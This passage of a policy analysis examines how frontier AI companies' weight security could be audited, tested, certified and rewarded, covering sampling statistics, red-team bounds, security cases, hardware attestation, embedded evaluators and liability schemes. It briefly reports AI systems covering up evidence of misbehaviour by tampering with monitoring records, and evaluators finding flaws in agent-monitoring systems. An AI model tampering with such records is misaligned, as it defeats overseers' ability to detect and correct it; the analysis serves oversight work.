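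An assessor has to inspect real accounts, servers and doors to find out whether a control works, and usually has time for only some of them. Suppose 10,000 accounts can reach a company's protected systems, and 1% of them lack the physical security key that SL2 requires. If the assessor checks 25 accounts at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require checking about 300 accounts. A small sample can reveal frequent failures, but it will probably miss rare ones, even though an attacker needs only one unprotected account.

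The assessor also usually samples from a list that the company supplies. If the company forgot to list a labelling vendor's platform, a larger sample won't find it. Assessors can reduce this problem by making their own list from network scans and cloud providers' bills.

Even a careful audit may not measure security well. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to test whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well suffer fewer incidents. Until they do, anyone who relies on a good audit score is partly assuming that it reflects good security.

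### What a Common Criteria level certifies

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. Their Evaluation Assurance Levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the product was evaluated more rigorously, which does not necessarily make it harder to break into.

The levels mainly describe how thoroughly a laboratory has checked the product. At EAL1, the laboratory tests whether the security functions work as the maker describes. At EAL4, it also studies the design and at least some of the source code. At EAL7, the maker must support the design with formal mathematical proofs.

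The laboratory checks the product against a security target, a document in which the maker defines which parts of the product the evaluation covers, which threats the product should withstand and what conditions it is assumed to operate in. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received EAL4 in 2002 against requirements written for well-managed users with no hostile intent and meant to stop careless or casual attempts to get past the security. The certificate could be accurate and still give customers little information about how well the system would withstand hostile attackers on the internet.

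Depth and strength are partly linked, because at higher levels the laboratory must also look for weaknesses that more capable attackers could exploit. But it still works within the boundary and assumptions in the security target. An AI company could therefore earn a high level for its main weight store while leaving the checkpoints on a cloud partner's servers out of the evaluation.

RAND's levels, by contrast, mostly leave open how thoroughly an outsider should check the protective measures. A useful rating would therefore give both the security level and the depth of the check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels, which could supply the second part.

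### What 20 failed attacks can prove

In an attack exercise, testers try to reach the weights or another agreed target. They can discover that two settings, each harmless alone, together let an attacker in, which a checklist would probably miss.

The result of a security test depends on what the testers are allowed to do. Gekker and colleagues write that companies often give testers too few resources, forbid realistic tactics, or have no way to ensure that flaws are fixed. They recommend stating the required expertise in person-years, setting an adequate budget, and allowing tactics such as planting malware and deceiving employees. Some exercises should be run without telling the security team, to test whether it notices. The company might then have two weeks to fix an urgent flaw, after which the testers check the fix.

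Testers may also want the company to hire them again, and experiments in other industries have shown that auditors' incentives affect what they report.

Suppose that none of these problems arises, and 20 independent attempts all fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 20 failures would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 14%, and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 14% the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

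| Independent attempts, all of which fail | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The true rate could be far below the bound, but the test can't show this. If the true rate were 14%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts also have to be independent. Twenty attempts by one team with the same tools and habits provide less evidence than the table suggests, because the team will probably overlook the same things each time. The company's systems also change between attempts.

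If one of the 20 attempts succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 22%. The company will presumably repair the flaw, but the repaired system is a different one, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Attack exercises are better at finding weaknesses than at proving that none remain, and the one success may be more useful than the 19 failures because it shows the company exactly what to fix.

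The bound applies only to attackers like the testers. Gekker and colleagues say that companies can generally hire teams to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, often at great expense, but that "no commercial service" can fully simulate OC5. At the top of RAND's budget ranges, 20 realistic exercises would cost $20 million for OC3, $200 million for OC4 and $20 billion for OC5. Companies also can't buy some of what makes OC5 attackers dangerous, such as a state's secret methods and long-standing access.

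Government teams could run better tests because they can draw on intelligence about real attackers. Gekker and colleagues recommend such tests, but a state may be reluctant to use its best secret methods on a private company, since each use risks revealing them.

Another option is to give the testers a head start. They might receive an employee's password, access to the building, full knowledge of the design, and the network access an attacker could gain through a flaw nobody else knows about. The exercise then tests whether the remaining defences would stop a state that already had these advantages, not whether a state could gain them.

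### An argument instead of a test

Operators of nuclear plants and railways can't cause accidents to measure how safe they are, so they may write a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. An AI company faces a similar problem in measuring its security and could write a security case in the same way.

Suppose it claims that an attacker who controls an ordinary server on its isolated network would need at least two years to copy a one-terabyte model. The argument could have four parts:

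1. Every copy of the weights is inside the enclave. The evidence is an inventory, automated searches for stray copies and attestation from the chips.
2. Data can leave the enclave only through a few listed outlets. Inspectors trace the cables and measure stray electromagnetic signals.
3. Together, the outlets pass at most 100 kilobits per second. Engineers measure the speed and prove mathematically that the device enforcing the limit can't exceed it.
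4. At that speed, a full copy takes two and a half years.

A reviewer can now challenge each part of the claim and could find a mistake that twenty failed break-ins might never have exposed. For example, if a thief could compress the model to a quarter of its size, copying it out would take only 7.6 months, and the claim would be false. The company would then have to lower the limit to about 32 kilobits per second or show that the compressed copy would be useless.

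The second part is the hardest to establish, since a capable state may know of an outlet that nobody has listed. Combining several defences can also create false confidence. If two layers each fail against 10% of attacks, both fail against only 1% as long as the failures are independent. But one bribe could defeat both layers if the same administrator manages them.

The company also has an interest in finding its own argument convincing, so someone independent should look for flaws in it. Attack exercises can help test individual parts of the argument. For example, testers who start with control of a server could try to send data out faster than the limit allows.

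A security case can show which assumptions a claim depends on and how good the evidence is for each, but it can't give a reliable probability that an attack by a leading state will fail. Such a case suits SL5, which RAND defines only by what a company could plausibly claim.

### Evidence from software and chips

A system may change the day after an audit. With continuous monitoring, software repeatedly collects the system's settings and compares them with the requirements. A daily check might have revealed within a day that Anthropic's classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms, but only if the check covered those platforms.

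Gekker and colleagues expect that tools will soon be able to verify who can access model weights and find badly configured infrastructure. They recommend using these automated checks in addition to periodic audits, since software can't check everything an assessor can.

Anyone who can change the settings may also be able to change the records of them. A company can make this harder by immediately sending each record to a separate organisation, but that doesn't help if the record was false from the start. An AI system may also tamper with the records. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating monitoring tools as critical to security.

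Hardware attestation makes the evidence harder to forge by having a chip sign it. As Ruiloba Portilla describes the process, each piece of software that loads when a machine starts calculates a digital fingerprint of the next piece before handing over control. The chip signs the fingerprints with a private key that should never leave the chip. A verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected values. This lets an outsider confirm what code a machine is running without seeing the weights or the customers' data.

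Attestation is useful evidence for some of the controls in RAND's higher levels, such as confidential computing. It doesn't show that the approved code is free of flaws. It also can't show that the company has no second copy of the weights on an ordinary server, because it covers only the machines that take part.

An attacker who extracts the private key can sign false evidence that looks genuine. Ruiloba Portilla notes that researchers have broken hardware protections, and that manufacturers can't patch a flaw in the hardware itself after production. IAPS adds that independent researchers struggle to study AI hardware because its designs are proprietary.

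According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced deployments of confidential computing depend on dozens of components, and compromising any one of them could expose the weights. Suppliers also have no common attestation format, which makes evidence from different chips harder to compare. A dedicated device that stores the weights and runs the model inside a tamper-resistant case would have far fewer components, but a complete version is probably several years away.

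### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose models run on other people's hardware. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires this, then produce signed evidence that combines the challenge with a fingerprint of the running software. Because each challenge is new, an attacker can't reuse old evidence. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates haven't been revoked and the evidence is fresh. If every check passes, it sends the decryption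 key in a form that only the approved software can open.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If so, the method works on real hardware under the company's own test conditions.

The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the machine requesting the key inside one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Pogorelec says a passing result confirms only that the code's logic works as written. A developer has to test the actual machines separately.

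The suite groups its tests into four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. These levels are unrelated to RAND's. A supplier could pass all four without showing that any chip protects a model, so a customer who hears "level 4" should ask what the supplier tested.

The standard also can't detect a stolen signing key, because signatures made with that key are still valid. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks against these chips and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Its standard could give a developer better control over a cloud partner or customer than a contract alone, but it isn't proof of protection against a state that can take the hardware apart.

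### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an extended period with access like an employee's. Unlike a visiting auditor, the evaluator can spend several weeks watching how people apply a rule and ask an engineer about anything that looks strange.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was admitting evaluators as part of this plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

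The pledge does not clearly cover weight security. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that evaluators could check a company's "training, deployment, operational, and safeguards practices". Security could count as an operational practice, but the list doesn't mention protecting weights from theft.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The access may include a good deal of information about security, but it is unclear whether it lets METR test the defences around the weights.

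METR's published work mostly concerns risks other than weight theft. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. But the list of publications on METR's website, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no review devoted to protecting weights from theft.

The other evaluators have narrower tasks, none of which amounts to checking a security level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is due to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended.

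OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and didn't let their work devices leave the premises. It later told them that it had fixed the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

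The number of evaluators also limits what they can check. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some areas will go unreviewed. Six people could still examine a narrow question thoroughly, such as whether Anthropic has listed every copy of one model's weights.

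Evaluators may also lack independence from the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

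### Details that help both sides

An outsider checking an egress limit would want to know its exact speed, which device enforces it and what traffic triggers an alarm. A thief could use the same information to work out how long the theft would take, buy and study the device, and avoid setting off the alarm.

Some security details are safer to publish than others. Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key, and a company could publish the design of any component that meets this standard. Alarm rules don't meet it, because they depend partly on attackers not knowing them. Secrecy probably helps more against criminals than against leading states, which may be able to steal the details anyway.

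A company that wants outsiders to believe its claim without publishing everything has three main options.

| Remedy | Who sees the details | What everyone else has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The public sees the report except for some passages | The company removed only what would help an attacker or harm legitimate interests |
| Cleared reviewers | A few vetted people see everything relevant | The reviewers are competent, independent and secure |
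| Summary rating | The assessor sees the evidence, and the public sees a grade | The grade covers the right systems and attackers |

Redaction leaves outsiders the most to examine, but a company can use it to hide embarrassing facts. Letting a reviewer see the full text helps. For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a version with five passages omitted from the public one, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Under METR's newer arrangement, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

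OpenAI's pilot had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose such removals, so readers could not tell whether the summary was complete. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future evaluations.

People who spoke to Reuters said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much tighter control over what embedded evaluators publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text.

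Cleared reviewers can examine details that would be too dangerous to publish, but they also give attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to weights or detailed security plans would be a much more valuable target. It should have to meet security requirements similar to those for the company's staff.

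The companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The second rule would protect trade secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies. Gekker and colleagues accept the need for vetted assessors and strict data handling, but argue that commercial secrecy shouldn't limit what assessors examine, especially in high-risk systems.

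A summary rating reveals the least to attackers but is the easiest to misread. The assessor could make it more informative at little risk by publishing the date of the check, the systems it covered, the class of attacker the testers imitated, the number of independent attempts, and whether the company refused access to anything. For example, "SL3 for all copies of the weights, after 20 failed attempts by OC3-style testers" would give a thief little help, but an insurer could calculate from it that the success rate for such attackers might still be as high as 14%.

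## Why a company would join a voluntary scheme

A company that adopts a high tier pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Whether it joins therefore depends partly on what governments, insurers and customers offer in return.

### What a company pays

Construction is the most visible cost. The clearest published figure comes from Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he puts full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars and proposes that the government own them and build them with industry. The figure doesn't separate security from the rest of the construction, so a company can't use it to work out what SL5 would add to a data centre it already planned to build. There seems to be no published estimate for reaching SL3 or SL4.

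The other drawbacks are harder to see on a budget. Egress limits and isolated enclaves slow down experiments, and strict vetting reduces the number of people who can run them. The nearest thing to a public figure for delay is Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run, which Amodei attributed only partly to protecting weights. A company at a high tier also can't rent computing capacity from whichever cloud provider has some free, because the provider's buildings, chips and staff would have to meet the tier's requirements too. When capacity is scarce, losing that flexibility may cost more than the security equipment.

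In return, the company is more likely to keep the lead it paid for in training. Nevo accepts that this gives AI companies strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. Those reasons probably justify SL1 and much of SL2, which resemble what any firm with valuable secrets would buy. The commercial case for higher levels is weaker. Nevo points out that Google DeepMind's published plan for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties was to reach SL2, which isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

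### Losses that fall on other people

If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

Suppose a security upgrade costs $500 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 20% to 10%. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the upgrade saves it an average of $200 million a year, so a company that counts only its own losses won't buy it. If the theft would also cost everyone else $18 billion, the upgrade saves society an average of $2 billion a year, four times its price. The company would buy the upgrade if doing so earned it a reward worth more than $300 million a year.

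These figures are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. But a company will tend to spend too little on security whenever outsiders bear much of the loss, even if its managers estimate the risk correctly.

### Waiting for rivals

Nevo's second explanation is competition. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies described the same pressure in a statement about automated AI research, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own.

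A thief can also choose the weakest target. Suppose a state tries to steal equally capable models from two companies. The attempts are independent, and each has a 60% chance of success against ordinary security and a 10% chance against a strong tier.

| Companies that adopt the tier | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 84% |
| One | 64% |
| Both | 19% |

The first company to adopt the tier lowers the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points, and the second lowers it by another 45. The first company therefore pays as much as the second but provides less than half the benefit to everyone else. It may also have to compete with a model as good as its own that was stolen from its rival.

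A voluntary scheme could let each company commit on condition that the others do. Companies may need an outsider to arrange this. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI developers who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, and sees a role for a third party between them. A conditional commitment still fails if one leading developer refuses to join, and a foreign competitor may have no interest in doing so.

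### Rewards that could change the decision

Government contracts are the most familiar reward. An agency can write a tier into a tender so that only companies that meet it can bid. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, federal procurement rules already require contractors to implement NIST's catalogue of controls. Congress did something similar for AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insiders, suppliers and theft. The act doesn't adopt RAND's levels.

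The contracts may be too small to pay for the highest tiers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's spending on rapidly adopting commercial AI at nearly $200 million in 2025. That is about 1% of the cost of a $20 billion facility. An agency might also require strong security only for its own isolated copy of a model, while the developer keeps the same weights on less secure servers for other customers.

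A company might join to get classified threat information, which it can't buy. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to report regularly on plots to steal or sabotage AI systems, and to speed up security clearances for key employees so they can read the reports. Access could depend on meeting a tier, which would also give the agencies some confidence that the company can protect what they share. But withholding a warning from a company below the tier makes a theft there more likely, so the government should send urgent warnings to everyone, though it could sensibly reserve detailed briefings for members.

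Insurers could charge companies less for meeting a tier. To set the discount, an insurer would have to estimate how much the tier reduces the chance of a claim, and there are too few known thefts of weights to do that. It would also have to trust what the company says about its security, and Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' security claims. Premiums for insurance against the company's own losses wouldn't reflect harm to others. Liability insurance premiums could, but only if courts were likely to hold the company responsible.

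Uncertainty about liability can also make insurance unaffordable and sometimes unavailable. Ball recalls that this happened in the 1980s to vaccine manufacturers, day-care providers and municipalities, among others.

Customers can require an AI company to meet a certain tier before they buy from it. Ball expects AI companies to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell to large firms, especially in regulated industries, so he thinks an official certificate might influence AI companies more than a fine would. But customers care mostly about their own data and reliable service, and copying the weights need not harm either. They therefore have more reason to demand secure deployments than secure weights. A certificate that works mainly as a selling point can also reward companies for appearing secure.

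Export permission could be worth much more. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, says this followed another company's discovery of a jailbreak, not a systematic comparison of models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted 19 days. A company would probably value highly a rule that let it operate abroad as long as it met a published tier. The June episode was less predictable because, according to Sexton, the government lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe.

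Faster permission to build would be a similar incentive. Ball approves of a proposal to relax federal permitting for large data centres that adopt strict cybersecurity. Companies would have this incentive while designing a data centre, when secure construction is cheapest.

### Ball's bargain

A safe harbour, or legal protection for companies that meet a stated standard, is the reward at the centre of Ball's proposal. It would work as follows:

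1. A legislature creates a government commission that licenses private oversight bodies with technical expertise and independence from industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses a body, which audits it once a year against published safety and security standards.
3. While the developer holds a certificate, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models can't sue it in tort, the branch of law that covers injury and damage.
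4. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can also withdraw it for breaking the standards.
5. The commission audits the private bodies too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If someone commits fraud by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He fears that unless AI developers get similar protection, judges and juries without technical knowledge will write the first real standards for AI, based on whichever cases reach them. The protection wouldn't cover a developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people, the victims could still sue the developer.

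Critics of such schemes fear that developers will choose the most lenient overseer and that overseers will relax their standards to attract them. Ball replies that if an overseer lost its licence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax overseer.

The threat of revocation works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. If one private body had certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry, and the commission might hesitate. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and reserves it for serious misconduct. Someone also has to discover the failure first, and a theft of weights may go unnoticed for years.

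Ball's proposal also leaves open whether a certified developer is liable for what a thief does with a stolen model. He describes the protection as covering misuse by customers or users, and a thief running a stolen copy is not a customer. A law based on his proposal should settle this. If the developer isn't liable, the certificate should require strong protection for the weights, since the developer would otherwise have even less reason to prevent theft.

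In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that complying with a federal scheme should not create a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. Lawsuits are one of the few ways to make a company pay for harm to outsiders. Giving them up makes sense only if certification would prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits does, and nobody has yet tested that.

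Ball suggests some compromises. The protection could apply only to incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. He acknowledges that a weaker safe harbour might attract fewer developers.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that private organisations certify AI, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405, from the same session, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill had become law when that year's session ended.

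### Two federal schemes

The voluntary framework under the June 2026 executive order assesses what a model can do, not how well its developer protects it. A classified benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the order calls for cybersecurity and protection against insiders for any model a company submits. But the order sets no security levels, and outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished framework does.

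Companies seem to join partly to avoid trouble with the government. De Mooy thinks they have probably calculated that resisting government pressure would hurt them more than complying. Campus Technology lists federal contracts, research funding and export controls as sources of that pressure, and expects large developers to cope best because they already have security teams and contacts in government. thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes Ball's warning that classified testing could turn into a licensing system in practice.

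The framework gives companies little to show customers. OpenAI's chief executive said publicly that the company had submitted its Astra model, but CBS News reports that neither companies nor the government has to publish results or disclose who took part. Customers therefore can't compare two models by their results or assume that a company that says nothing didn't take part.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy by arguing that the tests mainly give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities. That is a reasonable purpose, but it is different from rewarding good security.

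In September, Donald Trump signed an accord with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk of xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The article mentions no graded security requirements. Auditors could check a company against RAND's security levels, but if the accord names no level, the company can choose an easier test.

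Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more formal body to test AI models, modelled on the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, companies would have to pass them to sell in the United States. In TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Hassabis calls being tested a "prestige kind of asset", because it would mark a company as a frontier developer. The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, so the prestige would come from having a powerful model, not from guarding it well.

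### Where voluntary tiers meet the law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to adopting one of RAND's levels. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models.

A March 2025 draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security goal. The final version, published that July, doesn't specify a RAND level. Each signatory must define a security goal stating which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. These are roughly the attackers that SL3 covers. The code also lists security measures, but a company can replace many of them with alternatives that achieve the same objectives. A company could therefore comply with the code without following the SL3 benchmark.

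Three US states have laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Status | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework |
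| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted by August 2026 | Meet transparency, framework and reporting duties |

Under California's SB 53, a voluntary tier can become legally enforceable. A large developer must explain how it incorporates national, international and industry standards into its framework. It must follow that framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If a company writes "SL3 for all unreleased weights" into its framework, the state can penalise it for falling short, even though no law required SL3.

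Penalties for breaking a published framework make a precise promise more credible, but they also give companies a reason to avoid making one, because it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of only "appropriate protection". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a new data centre.

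ARI noted in 2026 that no law required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the EU code, with elements of SB 53, and said it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could publish something similar to satisfy its legal duties and still have weak security.

### The case for compulsion

A mandatory tier would address the competition problem directly. If every leading American developer had to reach SL3 by the same date, none would fall behind the others by going first. The requirement would also make companies spend more on preventing losses that fall on outsiders, without anyone having to calculate the right reward.

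Sexton objects that a company can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, which the United States wouldn't accept for medicines or nuclear energy. ARI says that over the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards.

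*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 with no named author, comes closest to a compulsory version of the tiers. It would give NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish its hazard levels. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check that the safeguards protected each model from theft and misuse.

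The scheme's main advantage is that a company would no longer choose its security level, define it and judge whether it had met it. Enforcement is less clear. In its section on defence AI, the proposal describes civil liability and penalties for companies that conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs, but it doesn't explain what would happen to a developer that honestly reported it had missed its level.

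Most other federal proposals concentrate on testing models, but a review before release comes too late to protect weights during training. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require the National Security Agency to examine powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let a judge halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

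Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that Congress could require companies to fix the vulnerability of their weights to theft before they train more powerful models. Such a rule would apply early enough, but it would still need a definition of "fixed", which a security tier could provide.

### The case against

Regulators may move too slowly. Sexton supports mandatory reviews but admits that new models appear within months, while government agencies can take years to act. Ball thinks a central regulator is poorly suited to such a fast-moving technology. A law that copied RAND's 2024 benchmarks word for word could soon require outdated defences.

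The government may also lack the means. Congress would probably give much of the work to the federal centre for testing AI, which has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Ten attack exercises at $1 million each, the top of RAND's range for OC3, would use the entire budget. The Associated Press also reports that officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House, which raises doubts about their independence.

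Opponents also worry about how a government would use its power. The order against Fable 5 had no published criteria, and a permanent authority could favour some companies over others. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, support some government action but want to avoid rules that disadvantage cautious developers or create a regulator likely to be misused. Five Democratic senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

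These objections apply more strongly to government control over which models a company may release than to a minimum standard for guarding weights. An examiner can check whether copies of the weights are on laptops without deciding whether the model is safe for the public. RAND's experts broadly agreed on the measures up to SL3, so a legal minimum at or below that level would have reasonable support. Requiring SL4 or SL5 now could force companies to spend billions on defences that may not work, so it makes more sense for the government to share the cost of building and testing them first.

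Any compulsory standard also has to get past a president who prefers self-policing. Wiblin says overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the next Congress. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would still need 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives. Wiblin thinks a measure against the theft of weights has a better chance than most, because nobody in Congress wants China to have the models.

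## When a tier signals security without adding it

Contracts, insurance discounts and protection from lawsuits give a company reasons to hold a tier. These benefits make its weights harder to steal only if the company has to improve its security to earn them. In this section, a badge is any public claim that a company meets a tier, whether the company or an outside body makes it.

### What a badge has to cost

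In economics, a signal is an action people choose, from which others infer a quality they can't see. The classic account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how productive applicants are, but can see how much education they have. In Spence's numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers 2. A unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money.

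Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. Because it raises pay by only 1, only the more productive workers study, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If education cost everyone the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

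A security badge distinguishes companies with strong security from those with weak security only if it is harder for the weaker companies to earn. A strict assessment makes it harder for them because they have more left to build before they can pass.

Even an accurate badge may add no security. In Spence's job-market example, education helps employers identify the more productive workers without making anyone more productive. Similarly, if only companies that already met SL3 applied for an SL3 badge, customers could rely on the badge, but the weights would be no harder to steal than before.

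A missing badge doesn't prove that a company's security is weak, either. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's signaling model to employers who can partly judge applicants for themselves. Some highly productive workers then skip the education that would signal their ability and go to the best-informed employers. An AI company that sells mainly to an intelligence agency with its own inspectors might likewise see no need for a badge.

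### When faking pays

A badge stops separating companies if a weak one can get it with documents alone. The following model illustrates this with invented figures, in millions of dollars, for the whole time a company holds the badge:

- *R* = 100 is the reward for the badge.
- *C* = 60 is the cost of real compliance.
- *F* = 10 is the cost of paper compliance, which means documents describing controls that don't exist or don't work.
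- *p* is the chance that outsiders find out.
- *L* = 200 is what the company loses if they do.

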